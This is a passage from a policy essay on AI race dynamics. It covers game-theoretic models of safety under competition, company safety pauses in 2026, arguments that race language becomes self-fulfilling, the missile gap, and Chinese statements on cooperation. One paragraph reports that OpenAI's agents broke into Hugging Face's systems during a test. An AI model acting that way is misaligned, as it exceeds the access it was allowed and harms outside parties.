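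Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can raise the total risk. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the chance of disaster at each attempt is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind can be willing to hold off, and above 20 percent the leader can be too. Reducing the risk per attempt from 18 to 16 percent might therefore make a disaster more likely overall. The researchers did not conclude that safety work is harmful, because each improvement lowers the risk once a technology is safe enough that states will use it anyway. Very hostile states reach that point sooner.

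On hostility they agreed with Armstrong and colleagues. Enmity sometimes made no difference in their model, but it never lowered the risk.

### Does a shared disaster restrain anyone?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that the fear of AI destroying both competitors would not make them slow down, however large the catastrophe. A player would suffer the same harm whether it or its rival caused the catastrophe, so the harm cancels out when the player decides whether to move first.

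Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* because the two companies in their model can pause at any time and watch each other. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and the danger begins when the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of that research. The companies race when the danger is low. At intermediate levels, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. When the danger is high, constant racing is no longer stable because each company does better by holding back.

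The danger may have to be quite high before companies gain by slowing down together. In the simplest version of the model, the risk is constant once AI is ahead of safety research. When AI starts level with that research, the companies do better by pacing together than by racing together only if the yearly rate of disaster exceeds the profit growth they give up. If racing made their profits grow by 20 percent a year and pacing by 10 percent, the rate would have to exceed 10 percent a year. Fudenberg and Koh assumed that companies count only their own lost profits, and noted that concern for anyone else would make restraint easier.

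They also found that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that can hide a new AI model for a while can build up a lead before its rival responds. Companies that can keep adjusting during a race need to see each other's progress to know whether rivals are keeping a promise to slow down. The 2013 warning about information applies to a different case, in which teams can't adjust once the race has started.

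### An experiment with people

All these models assume that competitors calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave. Participants played in pairs and chose safe or unsafe development in each round. Safe development moved them forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more, but increased their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, as in an earlier model of AI developers, *To regulate or not* (2019).

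In the main analysis of 338 people, players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. The two researchers had predicted that people would choose safety more often when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. A player's general attitude to risk didn't predict unsafe choices either.

The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, is less secure. It was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and the researchers looked for it only after their predictions had failed. The finding that players copied their opponents was more consistent, though it also came from the later analysis. It fits the idea that a developer who cuts corners encourages others to do the same, but players in a short game don't have to worry about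 customers, regulators or their reputation.

### The argument enters practice, 2018–2019

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI wrote that the last stage of developing AGI might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

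In terms of the 2013 model, the promise would reduce the number of teams and the enmity between two of them. But it applies only near the end of a race, and OpenAI would decide which projects were safe enough to help. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, which gave it a reason to keep racing until the promise applied. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later cited the promise as one of the ways it had given itself good incentives. The promise was still on its website in June 2026, but there is no public sign that OpenAI has ever acted on it.

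Paul Scharre applied the argument to armed forces in "Killer Apps" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2019). He thought the rush to deploy unsafe systems put each country in more danger than falling behind did. In his example, a government building an AI system to break into its enemies' computer networks might cut its tests short if it feared that an enemy was close to having the same thing. This could happen even if no enemy was close, and Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh had already argued that talk of a race could create such fear.

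Scharre had good reasons to worry about testing. When American F-22 fighters first crossed the International Date Line, their computers crashed, despite a long programme of tests. In 2018, government auditors found that many American weapons systems were vulnerable to simple hacking tools, and that the officials in charge often didn't know. Machine-learning systems are harder to test, because they can fail in situations their training data didn't cover, and an enemy will look for those situations. Scharre wanted more money for safety research, and teams to attack new systems before they went into service.

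Scharre had no example of a country that had fielded unsafe military AI because of a rival. The F-22 and the auditors' report show that armed forces sometimes test badly even without a race. Competition could make this worse, but it isn't the only cause. He still considered rushed testing a serious risk in 2021, when he wrote *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, wrote about companies. They argued that competition can lead companies to spend less on responsible development than they otherwise would, and called this a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all cooperated but each is tempted not to. They listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

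- the companies trust each other;
- they all gain if they cooperate;
- a company that cooperates loses little if others don't;
- a company that doesn't cooperate gains little;
- they all suffer if nobody cooperates.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (2019) proposed four strategies: correcting mistaken beliefs about whether cooperation is possible, working together on research problems, opening development to outside scrutiny, and rewarding companies that meet high standards. Outside scrutiny could help with most of the conditions for cooperation, since companies can trust each other more easily when someone checks their work.

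The argument depends on companies wanting to be safer than competition allows. Askell and colleagues believed this was true of many companies. All three listed OpenAI as their affiliation, so they knew one such company well but were not neutral. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* recounts that in 2024 several prominent safety researchers left OpenAI and other laboratories, complaining that release dates were taking priority over safety. Their complaints are evidence of pressure to move quickly, but they can't show how much of it came from rivals.

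Competition doesn't ruin safety in every industry. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of drug companies, which compete fiercely but can't sell a medicine until a regulator has approved their tests. In the terms of the 2013 model, a drug company that skips its trials therefore doesn't finish first. A company that sells a harmful drug also faces lawsuits, and doctors prefer drugs with a good record. AI companies had few such restraints in 2025, and their customers found it hard to judge whether a model was safe. A regulator would also have trouble copying the drug rules exactly, because a drug trial tests one product for one use, while people use a general AI system for thousands of things.

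### The companies in 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards weren't good enough. It dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor and Transformer, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what one would expect from the 2013 model, in which only a team with a large lead can take precautions without being overtaken. It is also good evidence that competition can weaken safety precautions, because Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety.

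A company that pauses alone may lose its place to a less careful one and do little to reduce the overall danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. When one slowed to the pace that would be best for all three, the others slowed only part of the way, and the combined risk fell much less than it would have if all three had done the same. This is a reason to replace a promise to pause alone with a promise to pause if others do.

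Events in the summer of 2026 were evidence against the idea that competition weakens safety precautions. In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported that OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models, according to the Associated Press. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for release in October.

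OpenAI and Anthropic did this without waiting for a rule that bound their rivals, so competition does not always prevent restraint. But they acted after real incidents had brought bad publicity and the threat of government action. The 2013 model includes only one possible disaster, at the end of the race, whereas actual companies have smaller accidents along the way and can learn from them. The pauses that had ended by September lasted only weeks, and a delay that short is much easier to accept than the loss of a place in the market. OpenAI began releasing its most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, that month.

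Some executives wanted to go further. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which meant slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of companies that were already ahead. They had a point, since a limit on speed would benefit a market leader. But self-interest doesn't explain why Amodei's rivals agreed with him, since they couldn't all be in the lead.

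Most of this competition was between American companies, for customers, investors and staff, so the US government could regulate it without China's agreement. But the longer an American slowdown lasted, the more it would matter how Chinese developers responded. That is a reason to seek China's cooperation on a slowdown of several years, but it is a weak objection to a few extra months of testing when Chinese companies are more than a few months behind.

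On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it includes no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. In his main example, three companies take 18 months to get from an AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. A common limit on research would extend the 18 months to 69 and reduce the risk to about 4 percent. If the companies kept racing but each had to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, the risk would still be about 54 percent.

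These numbers illustrate the argument and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18-month and 75 percent figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition in his model so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. He also assumed that safety knowledge builds up at a steady rate while companies wait, which is why extra time helps so much. If researchers learn to control powerful systems mainly by building them, slowing down would reduce the risk much less.

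## Whether talk of a race is itself a danger

Competition can weaken precautions whether or not anyone calls it a race. Some researchers also worry that calling it a race is itself harmful, because a government that believes it has a rival to beat may act in ways that create one.

Two Cambridge University researchers, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), made an early and influential version of this argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They wrote the paper in November 2017, four months after China published its AI plan, and presented it the following February at a conference in New Orleans, where it shared the best paper award. They accepted that the language of a race partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals.

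### Talking, racing and winning

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh separated the dangers of race language from the dangers of running a race and of winning one.

The language can do harm even if nobody is racing, because people who think they are behind have little patience for questions that take time, such as what AI should be used for and who should benefit. Chatham House (2023), a British think tank, warned that states might ignore ethical rules if gaining an advantage seemed urgent enough, or follow them only to get ahead. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines for AI, warned that developers could come to see ethical considerations as "impediments" and drop them.

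The dangers of a race between countries include corner-cutting on safety and governance and a higher risk of conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, which both would need. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing undermines itself. Supporters of racing usually assume that superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. If both are true, a country about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack before its rival finishes.

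Winning could be dangerous too, because it would put overwhelming power in the hands of one group. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh thought there were probably more groups they would not trust with such an advantage than groups they would. Katzke and Futerman argued that a race to superintelligence could also undermine liberal democracy in the winning country.

These arguments support different policies, though people often conflate them. If the United States and China are already racing, gentler language will not make either country test its systems properly. Someone who trusts the American government to use a victory well can still object to the risks of racing to win.

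Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh wanted AI researchers to help reduce all three dangers, and looked for other ways of describing AI that would encourage collaboration and responsible progress. Researchers are in an awkward position because anyone who warns the public about an AI arms race also repeats the phrase, as the signatories of the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons did.

### How the language could make itself true

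The most serious charge against race language is that it is a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that starts out false but becomes true because people act on it. For example, Chinese leaders might hear American officials call AI a race, infer that the United States wants superiority and means to use it against them, and respond by spending more on AI and hiding their progress. American officials might then notice the spending and secrecy and conclude they were right about the race.

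This is plausible, but each step needs its own evidence. A historian can easily show that leaders hear the language, since American officials speak in public and Chinese analysts read their reports. Showing that the words changed anyone's view of American intentions is much harder, because leaders also see what the other country does. The American chip controls of October 2022 would have looked hostile in Beijing however officials described them. To separate the effect of words from that of actions, a historian would need records of how officials reacted to particular speeches, or two similar policies that their makers described in different terms.

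Anyone arguing that race language increased spending has to show that the language came first. China's New Generation Plan, the Chinese decision that American writers cite most often, appeared in July 2017, before most of the American talk of a race. Four months later, Eric Schmidt responded to the plan by warning that China would catch up. The plan may have been a reaction to earlier American policy, such as the Pentagon's Third Offset strategy or the White House reports of 2016, but in that case Chinese officials were reacting mostly to American programmes rather than to talk of a race.

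Secrecy can alert a rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American and British journals. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a bomb project. Moscow also had evidence from its spies, who had already reported on British research. AI laboratories have become more secretive too, but mostly to protect their products from competitors, so a Chinese official would be wrong to take their silence as a sign of a state programme.

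The last step, in which a country takes its rival's behaviour as proof of a race, is well documented. American officials regularly cited Chinese plans when they asked for money. But this is evidence of a self-reinforcing cycle only if American language had helped to produce those plans.

However Chinese leaders react to the language, American officials and companies who talk of a race could alarm voters and lawmakers at home and lead the United States to speed up. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, told Transformer that this was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". This is an exaggeration, since Congress was slow to adopt the expensive proposals of the National Security Commission on AI. But the evidence for this effect is better than the evidence about Chinese leaders' reactions, because the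 speeches, budgets and bills are public. Once the United States has sped up, China has a reason to respond. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) argues that us-versus-them language wins government support at home but also encourages China to join a risky race.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes a different self-fulfilling prophecy. A country that fears falling behind may accept AI systems that are unsafe or insecure by established safety engineering standards. If it builds them into its armed forces and power grids, their failures could damage the international standing it was racing to protect, even if its rival never responded.

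### The missile gap

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a useful test because historians now know what both sides had. After Sputnik, many American experts believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and might use them for blackmail or a surprise attack. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, a research organisation close to the Air Force, later wrote that they felt they were "again in a desperate race with a powerful, totalitarian opponent", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022).

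The Gaither Report, a secret report by a panel of outside advisers, alarmed Washington in November 1957, and newspapers soon published its main points. John F. Kennedy attacked the Eisenhower administration over the missile gap with the Soviet Union, first in the Senate and again in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because American spy planes had found so few missiles, but he could not explain this in public without revealing what the planes had seen. The Air Force, which stood to gain the most missiles, gave higher estimates of Soviet strength than the Army and Navy did.

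By 1961, satellite photographs had helped show that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in missiles. In February Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, told reporters that there was no gap in the Soviet Union's favour. The next month Kennedy still asked Congress for more missile submarines and double the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. The Soviet Union began a large build-up of its own, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

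A mistaken belief about a race can lead a country to spend heavily, and the spending can continue after officials learn the truth. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, the military historian Lawrence Freedman has argued that domestic pressures can lock states into competitions as firmly as real threats do. The missile gap is a good example, because Kennedy had promised to strengthen American defences, and the armed forces and missile makers still wanted the orders.

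The missile gap is weaker evidence that American talk of a gap made the Soviet Union build up its missiles. The Soviet build-up had several causes, including the humiliation of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. The American talk may have suited Khrushchev, whose boasts had encouraged it. Americans were wrong about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but they did not infer hostile intent from the estimates, because they already thought it was hostile.

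*Are you really in a race?* treats the missile gap and the Manhattan Project as two versions of the same error, and warns about a possible third, an imaginary "AGI gap". Germany had decided against a full-scale bomb programme in 1942, three years before the Americans finished theirs. But in both cases the people who were wrong faced a real enemy and had few ways to discover their mistake in time. Photographs settled the argument about missiles, and asking people to stop saying "gap" would probably have achieved little. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists drew a similar lesson, warning against complacency and advising governments to collect as much intelligence as possible about their rivals, then assess it soberly, without deferring to the most alarmed people.

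### An experiment with American voters

In January 2019 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford University's Centre for the Governance of AI, published *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. It includes one of the few experiments from the period on how messages about an AI arms race affect people. The data came from a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults.

Everyone in the experiment first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Zhang and Dafoe then divided them at random into four groups. A control group read nothing more, while each of the others read a short news article:

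- a nationalist article, which argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China and quoted a national security official;
- an article about the risk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, which quoted Elon Musk;
- an article that gave the same warning but appealed to common humanity, quoting Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. Cooperation could include joint research or common safety standards.

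On average, people mildly supported both more military AI and cooperation. The two answers were almost uncorrelated, so someone who wanted more military AI was about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation. None of the articles changed average opinion much. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone hoping to warn the public about an arms race would have to explain that the two policies might conflict.

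Zhang and Dafoe's experiment is mildly reassuring, since people who had just read about an arms race still wanted to cooperate with the other side. It also suggests that a single nationalist article does not make many voters hawkish. But it cannot show that race language is harmless, because even the control group had read that an arms race was beginning. Zhang and Dafoe compared different lessons people might draw from a race, and did not test a description of AI that left the race out. A test of the framing itself would give one group the word "race" and another the same facts without it. It would also need to include officials, since a self-fulfilling prophecy about war and spending depends more on their reactions than on those of voters.

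### The rivalry behind the words

The strongest reply to Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh is that race language follows real rivalry, which would continue even if everyone stopped using the language. The United States and China disagree about Taiwan, trade and the balance of power in Asia, and each can see that AI might help the other's armed forces. The law that created the National Security Commission on AI never mentioned a race or a rival country, but readers still connected it with China. Even *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, which criticized the language, said that in practice an AI race had "long since established itself", though less visibly than in public debate.

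If this is right, campaigns against the language could do some harm by making people less aware of a competition they ought to be arguing about. NIPP (2026), a hawkish American defence think tank, also argued that agreements, the usual alternative, were unlikely to tame the rivalry and would probably disadvantage the United States more than China. It said China had consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations, and had used its power to stop other countries from enforcing them. This is a serious objection to agreements that rely on trust, but a weaker one to agreements that a country can check or can leave with little loss.

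A simple example shows when talk of a race could matter even if the rivalry is real. Suppose each of two countries values the outcome at 3 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If a country expects its rival to race with probability *p*, holding back has an expected value of 3(1 − *p*) and racing has an expected value of 2(1 − *p*) + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is below one half. Language that raised *p* from 40 to 60 percent would therefore switch the country's decision from holding back to racing, even if neither the technology nor the rival's plans had changed.

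But if racing alone were worth 4 instead of 2, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and changing the language would make no difference. Much of the disagreement about race language therefore depends on what people think a country gains by racing alone.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports the first version. It concludes, with some uncertainty, that racing is in a country's interest only if its opponent races too, and argues that holding back makes the opponent substantially less likely to race. Racing alone may also gain less than people expect. According to Lawfare, knowledge leaks from the leader through published papers and other channels, so when the leader speeds up, it often helps others catch up. AI Impacts, a research group, compared people who rush to build AI with people who play chess at a tournament where all the prizes are for checkers. Trying hard to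 win doesn't show that they are playing the right game. The group worried that talk of a race would excuse both moving fast at other people's expense and giving up on coordination.

These arguments can hold even if the United States and China are not friends, but only if a country believes it would lose little by holding back for a time. That is hard to believe when its rival works in secret.

### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

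Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 with a paper called "The Most Dangerous Fiction". This time he criticized the idea that the United States and China are racing to build AGI, and that the first to get it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. In a passage quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, he found that neither Chinese rhetoric nor the public evidence on investment and "concentration of relevant resources" showed that China was pursuing such a race. He called the story a dangerous fiction because the United States might make it true by acting on it.

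This claim is narrower than the one in the 2018 paper and easier to check. It can be true even if there is fierce competition over robots, chips or military software. But a self-fulfilling prophecy becomes more accurate as people act on it, so evidence from 2025 may not settle the matter for long. Transformer notes that China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". This cautious wording does not commit the government to any approach, but it goes further than the AI+ programme.

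*Against racing to AGI* gives further reasons to think that no race to AGI was under way in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries and leading laboratories, and developers were releasing many powerful models for anyone to download. These are good reasons to doubt that states were racing, but they are weaker evidence about companies, which were spending far more than governments and had their own reasons to hurry. If companies started a race, they could draw their governments into it.

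Most earlier critics had asked how the language of an AI race affects safety and relations between states. In 2024 Kerry McInerney examined the racial assumptions behind it, developing her argument about the "Yellow Peril". If she is right, these assumptions would help explain why the prophecy is persuasive. An official who thinks that China is hostile by nature will read a new laboratory in Beijing as a threat and pay less attention to evidence against this. Her analysis of American texts can show that such themes are present, but not how much they affect officials' judgement.

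The themes of AI race language can also hurt people whether or not there is a race. Between 2018 and 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, and prosecuted several scientists of Chinese descent over undisclosed ties to China. Some of the cases collapsed, including one against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The campaign would probably have existed without any talk of an AI race, but it shows that people with origins in a rival state are likely to suffer when suspicion of that state extends to individuals.

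### The Cambridge essays of 2026

*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Cambridge's AI and Geopolitics Project, also takes the self-fulfilling prophecy as its main theme. The Bennett School of Public Policy, which runs the project, says the race frame is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfil itself by narrowing the choices that politicians consider. That claim needs the same evidence as the 2018 version.

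Verity Harding accepts that countries will compete over AI, but she objects to calling this competition an arms race because the term encourages nationalism and leaves out middle powers such as Britain. She told Computer Weekly, in *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, that if leaders believe they are in a life-or-death race with no known finish line, the only rule is "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up". She recommended comparing it to the space race instead, because diplomacy had produced a set of rules for that rivalry.

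The record supports Harding in part. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* points out that the competition in space eventually led to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, under which space is "the province of all mankind". The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the treaty while both were still trying to reach the moon, so countries can reach an agreement during a race. But *Against the new space race* rejects the comparison Harding recommends, arguing that space race language makes technology seem zero-sum, presses governments to regulate less and favours high technology over social needs. Her version may also be hard to popularise, because politicians who mention the moon landing usually have the American victory in mind, not the treaty.

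The other contributors disagree with one another. The former Japanese foreign minister Kono Taro warned that countries such as Japan can lose influence if they become complacent about new technology, which is close to what many users of race language would say. Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, envoys for the Paris AI summit of 2025, rejected the race frame entirely, although President Macron had declared on the summit's opening day that France was in the race. John Palfrey, who runs the MacArthur Foundation, offered an alternative based on philanthropy. His *Countering the AI arms race* favours collective responsibility and "prudence over speed". This approach suits a foundation because it does not have to worry about a rival foundation overtaking it.

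Aleksei Turobov gave the most detailed alternative in *Beyond the AI arms race* (2026). He said it would be naive to deny that the United States and China are competing, but thought that focusing on a two-player race hid what everyone else was doing. His project analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including NATO, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). He expected the bodies to split into rival camps, but they had similar priorities, such as accountability, data protection and help for workers.

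Turobov calls rules "functionally equivalent" if they reach the same goal by different methods. His example is transparency. ASEAN wants citizens to know when an AI system affects a decision about them, while the Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC relies on officials who keep the final say. He argues that governments could cooperate more easily if they judged one another's rules by results and stopped asking for identical laws.

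This usefully corrects the idea that only two countries matter, but it has weaknesses. International bodies write their documents by consensus, so the documents naturally agree and may reveal little about what member states do. Telling a citizen that a machine made a decision also does not give an official the power to reverse it. More importantly, most of these rules concern how people use AI. Critics of racing mainly fear what will happen as American and Chinese developers build more powerful systems, and ASEAN cannot slow those developers down.

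### Talks between rivals

The United States and China were able to open talks on AI in 2026 even though their officials had often used race language, which suggests that such language does not make cooperation impossible. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, Transformer reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country except the United States set the global standard. Yet at about the same time, he was reported to be leading plans for official talks with China.

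After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, according to Axios. The next exchange was due by November. Reuters reported that Washington called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the name in the Chinese statement was the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". That weekend, Trump said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

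The announcement disproves the strongest version of the claim, that countries that talk of a race will not talk to each other. The United States and the Soviet Union also kept talking, and set up their hotline in 1963, in the middle of the nuclear arms race. American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, though they issued no joint statement. Fear of a race can be a reason to talk, because governments that expect accidents want to be able to reach each other.

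Race language may still limit what the talks can achieve. A channel for incidents requires little of either government, and each can stop using it at any time, so even a sceptic like NIPP would have less to fear from it than from a treaty. Sharing the results of safety tests would be harder. If a test found a dangerous fault in an American model, sharing the result would help Chinese developers avoid the same fault, which would be good for safety but would look like a concession to anyone who thinks of AI as a race.

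## How Chinese officials and scholars answered

Chinese officials had been calling for international cooperation on AI for years by September 2026, when China and the United States agreed to hold regular talks on it. In 2018 and 2019 they also warned of an AI arms race and said that China had to get ahead, sometimes making both statements within weeks. A Western writer who quoted only some of these statements could present China as either a peacemaker or a challenger.

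### Calls for cooperation

President Xi Jinping sent a letter to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, which opened in Shanghai on 17 September 2018. According to *China willing to share opportunities in digital economy* (2018), an English-language report by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi wrote that AI raised new questions of law, security, employment and ethics, which called for deeper international cooperation. He said China was ready to "jointly promote development, safeguard security and share the results", and he hoped countries would exchange technology, share data and open markets.

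Xi proposed no limits, and such exchanges would have suited Chinese companies, which relied heavily on foreign technology. The emphasis also changed with the audience. *President Xi Jingping sent a congratulatory letter to 2018 World Artificial Intelligence* (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, 2018) includes Xi's hopes for public services and city management, which Xinhua's English report left out. Later that autumn Tan Tieniu, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, cited the letter in a lecture to senior members of China's legislature, but mentioned only the domestic part (Tan, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, 2018).

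On 25 May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence launched the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, fifteen rules for developing, using and governing AI. One is to cooperate across disciplines, organisations and regions "so as to avoid malicious AI race". Another is to continuously research the risks of AGI and superintelligence. Peking and Tsinghua universities and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent took part in the launch, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019).

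The word "malicious" limits the objection so that it doesn't cover ordinary competition. The government-backed Beijing Academy soon competed hard itself. In June 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with ten times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI had likewise warned of a careless race in its Charter while building larger and larger models.

TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) pointed out that few people outside China had heard of Tencent's or Baidu's statements on AI ethics, though many Chinese researchers knew the English-language ones.

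The government's own principles followed on 17 June. New America's *Translation* (2019) gives all eight, written by an expert committee that the Ministry of Science and Technology had set up in March. The committee encouraged "open and orderly competition" but did not mention a race. It also asked for an international dialogue on standards, "with full respect for each country's principles and practices", a condition that would let Beijing reject foreign criticism of how it used AI at home. One of the committee's seven members came from Megvii, a face-recognition company that the United States put on a trade blacklist four months later over the surveillance of Uyghurs.

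Jeffrey Ding said on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that such statements "don't have teeth" unless someone enforces them or pays for research and for meetings between the two countries' experts. He thought the same of the principles that American companies published.

### Warnings of an arms race

The most detailed account of Chinese fears comes from Gregory Allen, an American at CNAS. He made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and met diplomats, military researchers and executives, most of whom he did not name. In CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), he reported that Chinese officials had recently begun to express concern about arms races in AI.

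One official told Allen that AI "will lower the threshold of military action", because a government may be more willing to attack if it risks machines instead of soldiers. Others feared that countries would misread each other because they had no agreed rules for military AI. Vincent (2019) reported in The Verge that one official had described to Allen how a drone incident might escalate by accident.

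In June 2019 Iran shot down an American drone, and President Trump called off a planned retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Iran may have fired more readily because no pilot was aboard, but the lack of a pilot also made it easier for Trump to hold back.

Fu Ying, a former ambassador to Britain and a senior member of the legislature's foreign affairs committee, spoke publicly about these fears in July 2018. She told the World Peace Forum, a conference in Beijing, that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed AI was a threat to mankind. "We believe that we should cooperate to preemptively prevent the threat of AI," she said. She added that China wanted a leading role in writing the rules. Her audience included foreign guests, and Allen noted that she played an important role in advancing Chinese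 interests with American think tanks.

But she also made the argument to Chinese readers, in a Chinese-language article on AI and international relations published in a Tsinghua University journal early in 2019. She proposed six principles for discussion, including peaceful use, under which countries should prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Later that year a research centre she headed at Tsinghua began unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

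In a September 2018 white paper, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, similarly called on the Chinese government to "avoid Artificial Intelligence arms races among countries". This is better evidence of real concern than a speech to foreigners, because the think tank was addressing its own government. But the white paper also summarizes a report that Allen had co-written at Harvard in 2017, so some of the concern he found in China may have come from American writing, including his own.

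A military scholar whom Allen met favoured "mechanisms that are similar to arms control" for AI in cybersecurity and robotics. He recognised that they might fail because AI is cheap, spreads easily and is hard to monitor. Kania had reached much the same conclusion in Washington.

Jack Ma, the chairman of Alibaba, was more dramatic at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019. He blamed the first technological revolution for the First World War and the second for the Second World War, and added, "This is the third technology revolution – we're coming." This is poor history because the first industrial revolution began well over a century before 1914. Allen took the remark as a sign that private companies shared the officials' fears.

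### Preparing to compete

On 31 October 2018, six weeks after his letter to Shanghai, Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leaders. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the official account quotes him calling AI "an important strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global competition in science and technology. He wanted China to be in the front rank of AI theory and to have the most important technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". He also asked officials to study the risks of AI and keep it "secure, reliable, and controllable". The account does not mention international cooperation or the United States.

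Xi spoke to the Politburo mostly about industry, health care, schools and other public services, so the competition he described was largely economic. DigiChina's editors noted that Chinese media covered the session prominently but gave much less detail in English, so foreigners who relied on the English reports would have learned more about Xi's offer to cooperate than about his plans to compete.

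Tan used similar language in his lecture to the legislature, calling AI "the new high ground in strategic competition". He was not describing a race to AGI, which he thought was at an early stage and had "a long way to go". He also warned that unrealistic goals had caused several slumps in AI research.

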